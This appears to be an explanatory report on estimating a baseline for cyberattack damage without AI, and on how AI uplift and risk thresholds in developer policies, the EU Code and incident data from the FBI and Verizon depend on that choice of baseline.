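# Estimating cyberattack risk without AI as the baseline for measuring AI uplift

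## What cyber risk consists of and how uplift is defined

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into computer systems, disrupt them, or steal from or through them. Criminals, political activists and governments all mount such attacks, and did so for decades before AI could write code or a convincing email. To estimate how much AI adds to the harm, an analyst compares the harm with AI to the harm without it. The no-AI baseline is the estimated frequency and damage of cyberattacks in a world where attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the change AI makes to attackers' results, measured against that baseline.

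Any statement about uplift therefore rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if attackers' access to AI had been different. The claim is only as precise as its terms. Two analysts who disagree about uplift may have counted different crimes or different costs, or one may have estimated a yearly average and the other the chance of a single disaster.

### Attacks and attackers

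Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or a supplier, sometimes from a hijacked mailbox, and persuades an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. Data thieves copy customer records, passwords or card numbers to sell them or extort the owner. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until ordinary users cannot reach it. Espionage is the theft of secrets, often for a state, by intruders who hope to stay unnoticed for years. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine on its own. Worms often combine an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, with a payload, the part that does the intended damage, such as wiping a disk.

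These kinds of attack overlap. A thief may use a deceptive email (phishing) to get a password, then sell it to a ransomware gang. An analyst who counts the theft and the extortion as separate attacks may count the same loss twice.

Attackers differ even more than attacks do. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, published a five-level scale of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) as part of a study of how AI companies might protect their models from theft. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. The scale grades operations, not people, so *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), matches each level to the actors who can reach it but go no higher. The study's head counts, in the last column, are rough because they rest on a small survey.

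| Level | Scale of the operation | Budget | Typical actor | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
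| OC4 | A hundred people with varied skills and state support, a year | Up to $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

Halstead and Righetti count each state as one actor, however many hacking teams it runs, which is why the numbers in the bottom rows are so small. The relative sizes of the groups matter more than any single estimate. There are so many amateurs that if AI raised one in a hundred of them to OC2, that level would gain 10,000 attackers, enough to double its size if the low estimate is right.

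Different kinds of attacker carry out different kinds of attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI built nine risk models, each for one combination of actor, target and method. They assigned phishing to OC1, data theft to OC2, ransomware and denial of service to OC3, sabotage of infrastructure to OC4 and espionage to OC5. They dropped combinations that looked unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking a power station. This is sensible for a baseline but less obviously so for uplift, because it would exclude amateurs who could carry out such an attack only with AI's help. Murray and colleagues partly address this by modelling ransomware and sabotage separately against small and large targets, to test whether AI lets the same attackers go after larger ones.

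### Which crimes and which costs

There is no agreed definition of cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI study, takes its definition from a classification by the US National Academies. Cyber-dependent crimes are attacks on machines, data or systems, such as ransomware, worms and denial of service. Cyber-assisted crimes are older offences, above all fraud, committed with the help of technology. Business email compromise can fall into either category, because the fraudster may have broken into a mailbox or may only have registered a lookalike address. The classification does not depend on motive, so it covers illegal intrusions by spies as well as thieves.

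Discussions of AI risk often cover only cyber-dependent risks, particularly the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Lukosiute and colleagues also include fraud, because police forces already report AI-enabled fraud and worry about more of it, and because most data thieves want personal information to sell to fraudsters. Much of the harm from a breach therefore falls on the people whose details leaked rather than on the company that lost them. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that this second reason has limits, since a long confidence trick that begins with a friendly text message needs no stolen database. Still, an estimate confined to technical attacks would leave out much of the harm those attacks cause and nearly all the harm from AI that writes persuasive messages.

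There is then the matter of what a crime costs. Lukosiute and colleagues distinguish four kinds of cost:

- Direct costs are money that passes from the victim to the criminal, such as a ransom or a payment to a fake supplier.
- Response costs are what the victim spends afterwards on investigators, replacement equipment, lawyers and fines.
- Defence costs are spending on prevention.
- Indirect costs take in days when staff cannot work, lost revenue and customers, stolen designs, harm to hospital patients, and a general loss of trust in online services.

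*Who Pays?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the pipeline operator Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million in 2021 and the casino company Caesars paid $15 million in 2023. Ransoms are the figures that reach the news, but the analysis adds that disruption, legal fees and recovery push the total cost of such attacks well beyond the ransom.

The two GovAI studies share two authors and report damage in the same currency, but they count different losses as damage. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate direct, response and defence costs and leave out indirect costs, because the available methods rely too heavily on judgement. For example, a company that discovers a spy in its network may spend years working out what the spy took, let alone how the loss affected its competitive position. Their definitions include ransoms in both direct and response costs, so anyone adding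 the two must avoid counting ransoms twice. Halstead and Righetti include lost revenue and reduced consumption when they estimate a worm's damage. A worm that wipes data may bring its creator no money, so counting only direct costs would put its damage near zero.

### Damage from the victims' side and from the attackers' side

An analyst can build up the total from either end. Lukosiute and colleagues start with victims:

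Total damage = sum over crime types of (population × victimisation rate × mean cost per incident)

The population is whoever could suffer the crime, such as all adults or all registered businesses, and the victimisation rate is the share that suffers it in a given period. Suppose a country has a million firms, 2% of them suffer a ransomware attack in a year, and the average attack costs $10,000. Ransomware then costs these firms $200 million a year. The analyst repeats the calculation for each crime and adds the results. If many firms suffer more than one attack a year, the analyst must use the cost per victim rather than per attack, or the total will be too low.

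The cost in the formula has to be the mean, which is the hardest average to estimate. If nine victims lose $1,000 each and a tenth loses $991,000, the typical loss is $1,000 but the mean is $100,000. A sample that misses the tenth victim understates the mean a hundredfold. Cyber losses often have this kind of heavy tail, where a few very large events make up much of the total.

The other formula starts with attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take the standard definition of risk from engineering, in which risk is the frequency of some triggering event, times the probability that it leads to harm, times the size of the harm. For deliberate misuse they split the frequency in two, which gives four risk factors:

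Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

They separate the two parts because AI could affect each for a different reason, since it might draw new people into crime and might also let existing criminals work faster. The probability of success is itself a product of probabilities, because most attacks need several steps to succeed. An attack with five steps, each with a 55% chance of working once the previous one has worked, succeeds about 5% of the time.

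Multiplying averages in this way is accurate only when the factors are uncorrelated, and among real attackers they are correlated. If 100 actors average 20 attempts a year and a 5% chance of success per attempt, the formula gives 100 successes a year. If half of them are careless, with 30 attempts each at 2%, and half are careful, with 10 attempts each at 8%, the averages are the same but the true number of successes is 30 plus 40, or 70. This is a good reason to model amateurs, gangs and states separately and then add the results.

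### Uplift in an invented example

In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year to extort money from companies. One attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. AI then becomes available, and the groups make more attempts and slightly better ones.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
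| Probability of success | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Successful attacks per year | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1.0 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $90 million | 1.8 |

The uplift is $40 million a year as a difference and 1.8 as a ratio, an increase of 80%. Murray and colleagues work mostly with ratios. Two of their components are volume uplift, the ratio of total attempts with AI to total attempts without it (1.5 here), and efficacy uplift, the same ratio for the probability of success (1.2). They also describe target uplift, when AI lets an attacker go after larger or better-defended victims, but offer no simple equation for it.

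Because the components of risk are multiplied together, their separate effects do not sum to the total uplift. More attempts alone would have raised the damage by $25 million, and a higher success rate alone by $10 million. The remaining $5 million comes from the two increases acting together, so it cannot be assigned to either one alone. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing logarithms, which turn products into sums. By this method, the extra attempts account for 69% of the uplift and the higher success rate for 31%.

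The same events can also be measured from the victims' side. If the possible victims are 50,000 companies, the victimisation rate rises from 0.2% to 0.36% while the mean cost stays at $500,000, so the total again goes from $50 million to $90 million. A perfect survey of victims would pick up the whole rise, but it could not show whether attackers made more attempts or a larger share of attempts succeeded, because companies rarely notice every attack that fails. The attackers' formula separates the two, but it needs numbers that attackers do not publish.

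The 6% success rate should also reflect any help AI gives defenders. If AI helped companies as well, so that only 4% of attempts succeeded, the groups would still make 50% more attempts than before, but damage would be $60 million and the uplift $10 million. Halstead and Righetti explicitly assume in their formula for added damage that defenders gain nothing, and they treat the balance between attack and defence as a separate and uncertain question.

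Whether to report uplift as a difference or a ratio depends on how the estimate will be used. A ratio is easier to apply in other settings, but it can't be converted into money without a known baseline, and a threshold in dollars requires the difference. Analysts also use different baselines. Murray and colleagues assume a world where attackers have no AI, or none that noticeably helps them. Halstead and Righetti assume a world where AI improves no further, so their baseline includes any help attackers already had from AI. Both comparisons are called marginal risk, but that term is better reserved for the risk that one particular model or release adds compared with a stated alternative.

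### Expected damage and the chance of a very bad year

The $50 million in the example is an expected value, the average of the year's possible losses weighted by their probability. Halstead and Righetti give the simplest case, in which a 20% chance of an attack that costs $10 billion means an expected damage of $2 billion, although the actual loss would be either $10 billion or nothing.

Very different risks can have the same expected damage. In the example, if attempts succeed or fail independently, about two years in three will have between 90 and 110 successful attacks, causing between $45 million and $55 million of damage. A single worm with a 0.5% chance per year of doing $10 billion of damage also has an expected annual damage of $50 million, but 199 years in 200 pass with no loss. The probability that damage exceeds $1 billion in a year is practically zero for the extortion groups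 and 0.5% for the worm. If AI raised the worm's chance to 0.9%, the uplift in expected damage would be $40 million, or 80%, the same as for the extortion groups.

For rare events, the attackers' formula needs correcting because it gives the expected number of successes, not the chance of at least one. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each yield one expected success, but only a 65% chance of at least one. Halstead and Righetti therefore multiply together the chances that each class of attacker does not launch a worm, and subtract the product from 1.

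They also asked their survey respondents for both measures, the probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more and the total expected damage. Either can change without the other. For example, many small worms would raise expected damage without changing the probability of a $10 billion attack. The difference matters for policy because, as Lukosiute and colleagues point out, AI companies' safety frameworks typically concern single events that do large-scale harm, while most cybercrime does its damage through many small ones.

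A third kind of statement, easily confused with these, describes how confident analysts are about an average. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on method, want analysts to be able to claim 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. The probability that damage passes $1 billion in any given year could be far lower than 90% if most of the expected damage comes from one rare catastrophe.

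## Why uplift needs a reference point, and which one

AI companies and governments want estimates of uplift so they can decide whether to release a model, restrict access to it or require stronger safeguards. These decisions depend on the harm a model would add, not on the total harm from cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, based mainly on surveys of victims. A company that refused to release models while cybercrime cost more than $100 billion a year would have to withhold even a model that was useless to criminals.

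In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that where AI worsens an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, a limit should usually apply to the increase AI causes. They call this increase marginal risk and cite Kapoor and colleagues (2024) for the argument. The reasoning is that withholding a model can only prevent harm that the model would have caused, not harm that would happen anyway.

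The quantity of interest is therefore a difference:

Added harm = harm with AI − harm without AI

Surveys and incident records give some idea of how much damage cyberattacks cause when attackers have AI. We can only estimate how much they would have caused in the same year without AI, because that year never happened. Anyone who attributes $50 billion of last year's damage to AI has assumed a figure for the damage without it, even if they didn't state it.

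Subtracting the baseline from a later damage total is a poor way to measure AI uplift. Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for their baseline estimate. If a later survey found damage of exactly $600 billion, the change could be anything from a rise of $500 billion to a fall of $400 billion. They conclude that such totals are too uncertain to show AI's effect, even after the fact. They propose multiplying the baseline by a percentage increase that analysts estimate from other evidence, such as safety tests, traces of AI-written code in malware and the judgement of a standing panel of experts. An uplift of 20% would then mean between $20 billion and $200 billion of added damage. That range is tenfold even without any uncertainty about the 20%, but a better baseline would narrow it.

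### What the baseline does to thresholds

The uplift needed to reach a dollar threshold is the threshold divided by the baseline. The middle column below uses Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate of the baseline, and the outer columns use the ends of their interval.

| Added damage per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
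| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The top row comes from AI companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's original policy referred to a similar amount, but Lukosiute and colleagues note that the company later dropped the figure. "Hundreds of billions" is less precise than the table suggests. Read literally, it means at least $200 billion, and reaching that would require 40% uplift on the central estimate.

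Lukosiute and colleagues call a 20% increase relatively modest and say criminals could achieve it by using existing methods more efficiently. That description fits their central estimate, but at the low end of their interval AI would have to double cybercrime. However, they leave out indirect costs such as stolen designs and lost trust, and counting those would raise the baseline and lower the uplift needed.

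The 20% is also an average over the whole baseline, so a small overall uplift can require a very large change in the crimes AI affects. About $100 billion of the baseline is spending on prevention. If AI raised losses but left that spending alone, the remaining $400 billion would have to grow by 25%. If AI helped with only one type of crime that costs $50 billion a year, that cost would have to triple.

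To get the 0.2% in the bottom row, Lukosiute and colleagues compare annual damage with the $1 billion threshold used by both the AI company xAI and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published partly to comply with the same law, specifies losses of $1 billion "arising from a single incident". A model that made many small frauds slightly more profitable could add $1 billion, or even $100 billion, to annual losses without meeting that threshold. For a single-incident threshold, the analyst needs to know how often attacks of that size would happen without AI, which can't be worked out from a yearly total.

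Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly reserves its closest tracking for risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Lukosiute and colleagues think this emphasis on sudden events may create a blind spot, because even a modest AI-driven rise in ordinary cybercrime could cost more than $100 billion a year.

### Attempts to do without a baseline

Experiments also use a baseline, which is the control group. Researchers give some participants an AI system, leave the control group without it and compare the results. This gives them a ratio without estimating anything outside the experiment. But the control group only shows how well certain people did on certain tasks without AI, so an analyst who wants to know about harm still has to find out how much damage depends on those tasks.

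Suppose an experiment finds that AI raises attackers' success rate by 50%. If 30% of attackers use it, and they are otherwise typical, damage from that type of crime rises by 15%. The same experimental result would therefore mean an extra $30 billion a year in damage for a crime that costs $200 billion a year, but $30 million for one that costs $200 million. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about deaths. Heart attacks kill so many more people than sharks do that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

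A ratio is enough to rank two models, or to check whether a model has crossed a threshold that is itself a ratio. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model reached "medium" cyber risk if it increased attackers' productivity at key tasks by a certain factor (OpenAI's example was two). Applying that rule doesn't require a dollar figure, but choosing a factor of two rather than 1.2 or ten depends on how much harm would follow. OpenAI described its thresholds at the time as speculative.

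Capability thresholds raise a harder challenge, since companies routinely use them without estimating risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest AI developers, reports that they are the most common kind of threshold for cyber risk. It explains that developers can test what a model can do, whereas thresholds that limit risk directly are hard to apply reliably because future risk is so uncertain.

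A recent case supports this view. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its judgement on preliminary tests of Astra's abilities and paused some work as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Waiting for an estimate of annual damage would have delayed the decision and probably not improved it.

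So a company can apply a capability threshold without a baseline, but it needs one to choose the threshold sensibly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets thresholds at capabilities that would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, which implies a comparison between two levels of risk. Murray and colleagues, in their paper on method, object that companies measure only the source of the risk and so miss much of what determines the harm, such as how attackers behave and whom they target. Aviation regulators start from the risk itself. The paper gives the example of the US aviation authority, which requires that failures serious enough to prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

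*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) translates companies' capability thresholds for cyber risk into added expected harm per year. Every number in the calculation is an illustrative assumption, so the results can't be used to judge whether a company's threshold is in the right place. But they let people debate how much harm a threshold implies, which is difficult when the threshold is only that a model must not help attackers "significantly". Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be checked against later data. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly estimates show no change, analysts know they must revise the model. This test works only for large effects, since current estimates of total damage would not reveal an uplift of 20%.

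Attacks that have never happened are a separate problem, because the ratio is undefined if the baseline is zero and almost meaningless if it is tiny. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an unprecedented $100 billion attack to 1 in 1,000. The ratio is 100 if the chance without AI was 1 in 100,000, and 1,000 if it was 1 in a million. No one could tell those two baselines apart, yet the ratio changes tenfold. The increase in expected damage hardly changes, from $99 million a year to $99.9 million.

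This is a good reason to report differences, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for all added risk. A difference still requires a baseline, but here the baseline is so small that its exact value doesn't matter, and the difficulty is in estimating the risk with AI. An analyst also has to show that the baseline is small. An event with a 2% chance each year is more likely than not to be absent from a 30-year record, so its absence is weak evidence that the yearly chance is near zero.

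OpenAI draws a similar distinction with its two thresholds. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" covers capabilities that open new routes with no ready precedent. An analyst could reasonably report both a ratio and a difference for a model at the High level, but a ratio would be misleading for Critical capabilities.

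### No AI, existing tools or existing models

The cleanest baseline for measuring uplift is a world without AI. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* starts from this baseline and compares it with a world where every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. Neither world exists today, so the comparison estimates how much difference AI could make once attackers adopt it, which may be far more than it has made so far.

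A world without AI still contains everything else attackers use, including search engines, stolen passwords, ready-made hacking tools and criminals for hire. When OpenAI explained its thresholds in 2023, it argued that finding weaker software flaws would not remove a real obstacle for attackers, because they could already buy such flaws cheaply. An experiment that denied its control group a search engine would wrongly credit AI with knowledge that anyone could look up.

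Search engines and existing tools can serve as the no-AI baseline only while they contain no AI themselves. A search engine that writes its own answers uses a language model to do so. Unless the analyst fixes a date for the baseline, "existing tools" will include each new generation of AI, and the measured uplift will shrink even if attackers are becoming more dangerous.

The remaining option is to compare a new model with those already available. Suppose cybercrime would cost $500 billion without AI, existing models have raised that to $560 billion, and a new model would raise it to $570 billion. Cybercrime would then cost $70 billion (14%) more than it would without AI, which is the combined effect of all AI models. It would cost $10 billion (1.8%) more than it does with existing models, which is the effect of releasing the new one.

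*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with others can help in judging a particular release, but warns against making that the only comparison. Part of the reason is that the other models may be withdrawn. A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) after publishing them. Suppose a developer justifies publishing weights by pointing to an equally capable model that a competitor runs online. If the competitor later withdraws its model, the published weights will still be available even though the justification no longer holds.

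### Reference points in companies' policies and the EU Code

OpenAI's choice of reference point has developed over time. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, its 2023 framework compared a model with "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". Its cyber risk thresholds had no such reference point, although an illustrative scorecard included a test of whether security professionals found more flaws with GPT. The framework did not use the resources available in 2021 as a baseline or mention that date.

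In the 2025 version, to qualify for the company's closest tracking, a risk must be "net new", meaning that attackers could not achieve the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI. OpenAI's example of existing tools is those "available as of 2021". The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the same date. A model meets it if it helps novices more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. The cyber threshold has no date, and a model meets it if it removes "existing" bottlenecks to larger operations.

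The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps this difference. It retains the 2021 comparison for biology and chemistry, but its lowest cyber tier includes models whose help is equivalent to that of publicly available resources. Those resources now include AI models that anyone can download, so on a strict reading, each new public model widens the range of help that falls in the lowest tier.

The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds of several developers. Their reference points vary, and some thresholds have none.

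| Developer | Cyber threshold, in brief | Reference point in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | Ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | None stated |
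| Meta | Named outcomes, such as automated compromise of a well-protected company or widespread damage from scaled-up fraud | None needed to recognise the outcome |
| Microsoft ("High") | Meaningful uplift to less skilled attackers in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | None stated |
| OpenAI ("High") | Removal of existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Existing bottlenecks, with no date |

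Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the definition of added harm used here because it refers to additional expected harm. Two assessors could still reach opposite conclusions if they measured the addition from different starting points. Meta's approach avoids this problem when assessors identify an outcome, but not when they decide how far AI caused it. Online fraud, for example, already causes widespread damage. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to use their own judgement.

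Companies also revise these policies often, so the wording above may not be current. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It matters whether the new version keeps 2021 as a reference point, because that is one of the few fixed dates in any of these documents.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that this could cover a large increase in small attacks as well as a single disaster. The phrase specifies neither an amount of damage nor a baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, describes the risk as significantly lowering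 the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Both descriptions are comparisons, but the framework doesn't state the baseline for either.

### The dispute over moving baselines

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines for their models: human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. When the baseline is the latest models, it rises with each release. The paper calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without anyone detecting it, and credits the idea to Alaga and Chen (2025).

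Suppose regulators agree that AI must not raise cybercrime damage by more than 20%, and each developer measures its new model against the models already released. Five releases follow, each adding 4% to the damage at the time:

1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 × 1.04 ≈ 1.22

Together, the five releases have raised damage by about 22%, which is past the limit, even though each one passed its own test comfortably. On a baseline of $500 billion, that is about $108 billion a year, and no single release added more than $24 billion. Eighteen such releases would double the damage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls this way of comparing open-weight releases a slippery slope and warns that it could produce exponential growth in risk.

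The example assumes that each 4% comes on top of the damage from earlier releases. If each model would add 4% on its own, but attackers need only one of them, five models might add little more than 4% in total. If a developer reports 4% uplift without naming its baseline, readers cannot tell which case applies.

Developers can reasonably reply that each should answer only for what its own release changes. Refusing to release the fifth model would not undo the first four. If the model adds nothing that criminals can't already get, withholding it protects no one and deprives legitimate users, including defenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts much of this argument. It says that an open model that merely copies cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, and it recommends lighter checks for models well below the most capable closed ones. But it adds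 that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm the model could cause later, and that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

OpenAI's policy includes a version of the reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. This condition rules out some abuses, but its effect depends on whether an increase is measured from the level of risk before the competitor's release or after it. If it is measured from the level after the release, a second dangerous model might not count as an increase.

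The reply is weakest when developers anticipate one another. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise damage from $500 billion to $600 billion, and attackers need only one of them. Each company reasons that the other will release anyway, so its own release adds nothing. Both release and damage rises by $100 billion, but neither company's assessment includes any of the increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

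Comparing a model with existing ones is therefore a fair way to judge what one developer's decision changes, but a poor way to judge whether total risk has become unacceptable. Judging total risk requires a baseline that does not shift as new models are released, such as the no-AI baseline. Defences, targets and the number of people online have all changed since 2021, and AI did not cause all of those changes, so the baseline should be what attackers could do to today's targets without AI. This becomes harder to estimate as AI use spreads.

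A fixed baseline can also treat developers unequally. In the five-release example, damage is 17% above the baseline after the fourth release, so the fifth would push it over the limit. Its developer would have to hold the model back even though it adds the same 4% as each of the others. To divide a shared limit fairly, developers would have to agree on a common baseline, or a regulator would have to impose one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies currently have no shared baseline.

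## What recorded incidents show

Records of past attacks are the most direct evidence of the harm cyberattacks do. Police forces, investigators, insurers, regulators and criminals all keep such records. But an attack is recorded only if somebody notices it, reports it and fits it into one of the available categories. Many attacks go unrecorded, so analysts have to scale the records up to estimate the total, and the estimate depends heavily on how they do it.

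### Complaints to the FBI

Victims report online crimes and their losses on the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) website. FBI analysts review complaints where appropriate, give each a single crime type and adjust the loss if necessary. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024.

Cyber-enabled fraud, the FBI's term for roughly what this report calls cyber-assisted crime, made up 85% of these losses in 2025. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion and business email compromise $3.0 billion. Ransomware accounted for $32 million, or 0.15% of the total.

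The losses are mainly direct costs, and some of the money is recovered. In 2025 an FBI team froze $679 million that criminals had tried to steal. That is only 3% of the reported total, so recoveries of this kind can't make the total badly wrong, although complaints that were never filed could.

Lukosiute and colleagues turn the IC3 total into a global estimate with two multipliers. The first is 10, because they assume that victims report 10% of losses. The head of IC3 said that complaints represented only 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues find the basis for this unclear, but note that Britain's National Crime Agency gives a rate of about 14% and that businesses seem to report 10% to 18% of cases. The second multiplier is 3.8, the ratio of world GDP to US GDP. The last column below applies the same multipliers to the newer FBI total.

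| Step | 2024 complaints | 2025 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Multiply by 10 for a 10% reporting rate | $166 billion | $209 billion |
| Multiply by 3.8 for the world | **$631 billion** | **$793 billion** |
| Same calculation with a 90% reporting rate | **$70 billion** | **$88 billion** |

Varying the reporting rate alone changes the estimate ninefold. Lukosiute and colleagues consider 90% extreme, and have low to moderate confidence in the method even for estimating direct losses.

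The upper estimate rises by $163 billion in a year, more than the $100 billion of added damage discussed in the previous section. This doesn't show that AI increased losses, or even that crime rose. The FBI would have received the same complaints if true losses had stayed the same and the reporting rate had gone from 10% to 12.6%, and nobody measures the reporting rate precisely enough to rule that out.

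The GDP multiplier of 3.8 also counts foreign victims twice, because almost $1.6 billion of the losses in 2025 came from complainants outside the United States. Excluding those losses lowers the $793 billion figure to about $730 billion.

A bigger problem is that losses may not be proportional to GDP, and within the United States they aren't. In 2025, Californians reported losses of $9.3 million per 100,000 residents, about four times the $2.3 million Louisianans reported, although California's output per person is less than twice Louisiana's. Some of the gap comes from Californians filing more complaints, but their average loss was also much larger.

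### Who reports, and who doesn't know

Under-reporting means that victims know about a crime but don't report it to whoever keeps the record. Multiplying reported losses by 10 corrects for this only if unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones. Lukosiute and colleagues think it plausible that victims with larger losses are more likely to report them. Someone who wires $400,000 to a fraudster has more reason to file a report than someone who loses $40 to a fake shop, because the FBI may be able to freeze the money. In 2025, it froze 58% of the money at stake in the cases where it tried.

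Suppose fraudsters cheat 900 people out of $1,000 each and 100 people out of $20,000 each, for a total of $2.9 million. If 50 people from each group complain to the police, the reporting rate is 10%, but the complaints cover $1.05 million, or 36% of the money. The correct multiplier for reported losses is about 2.8, and multiplying by 10 would overstate the damage by a factor of 3.6. Using 2.8 instead of 10 lowers the worldwide estimate based on the IC3 total for 2024 from $631 billion to about $177 billion.

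The numbers in that example are invented, and no one has published the share of losses, rather than of victims, that is reported to IC3. For some crimes the bias may run the other way, because a company hit by ransomware can lose millions and still prefer to keep quiet. The FBI describes its figure for ransomware losses as artificially low, because some companies report an attack without giving a loss and others go to a local FBI office instead. The figure also normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help. Victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures, may also keep quiet. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025 but says that shame and fear often stop victims from seeking help.

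Detection bias arises when victims don't know there is anything to report. In a typical cryptocurrency investment scam, the victim sees fake profits on a fake trading platform and keeps paying in. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of such scams, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. Until someone told them or they tried to withdraw their money, they would not have filed a complaint or reported the scam in a survey, so surveys, the usual correction for under-reporting, don't correct this bias. Detection bias is probably worse for espionage.

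Detection bias also affects the details of reported crimes, because victims may not recognise that AI was used. For example, the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if it refers to AI.

### Investigators' cases

Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred organisations, including forensic investigators, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. It describes each case in a common vocabulary called VERIS, which covers who was behind an event, what they did and what they affected. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. More than 22,000 of the incidents were breaches, in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data.

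These cases differ sharply from the FBI's. Ransomware was involved in 48% of Verizon's breaches but made up 0.4% of IC3 complaints. Companies call investigators when their systems stop working, while individuals who fall for a scam report it to the police, if they report it at all. Taking the mix of crimes from either source alone would badly distort the baseline.

Verizon's cases also give a sense of how much ransomware money the FBI misses. Of Verizon's ransomware victims, 31% paid, with a median payment of $139,875. If 31% of the 3,611 organisations and people who reported ransomware to IC3 had each paid that amount, the ransoms alone would have totalled $157 million, about five times the losses the FBI recorded. This check is rough because Verizon's victims come from many countries and may be larger than those who complain to IC3.

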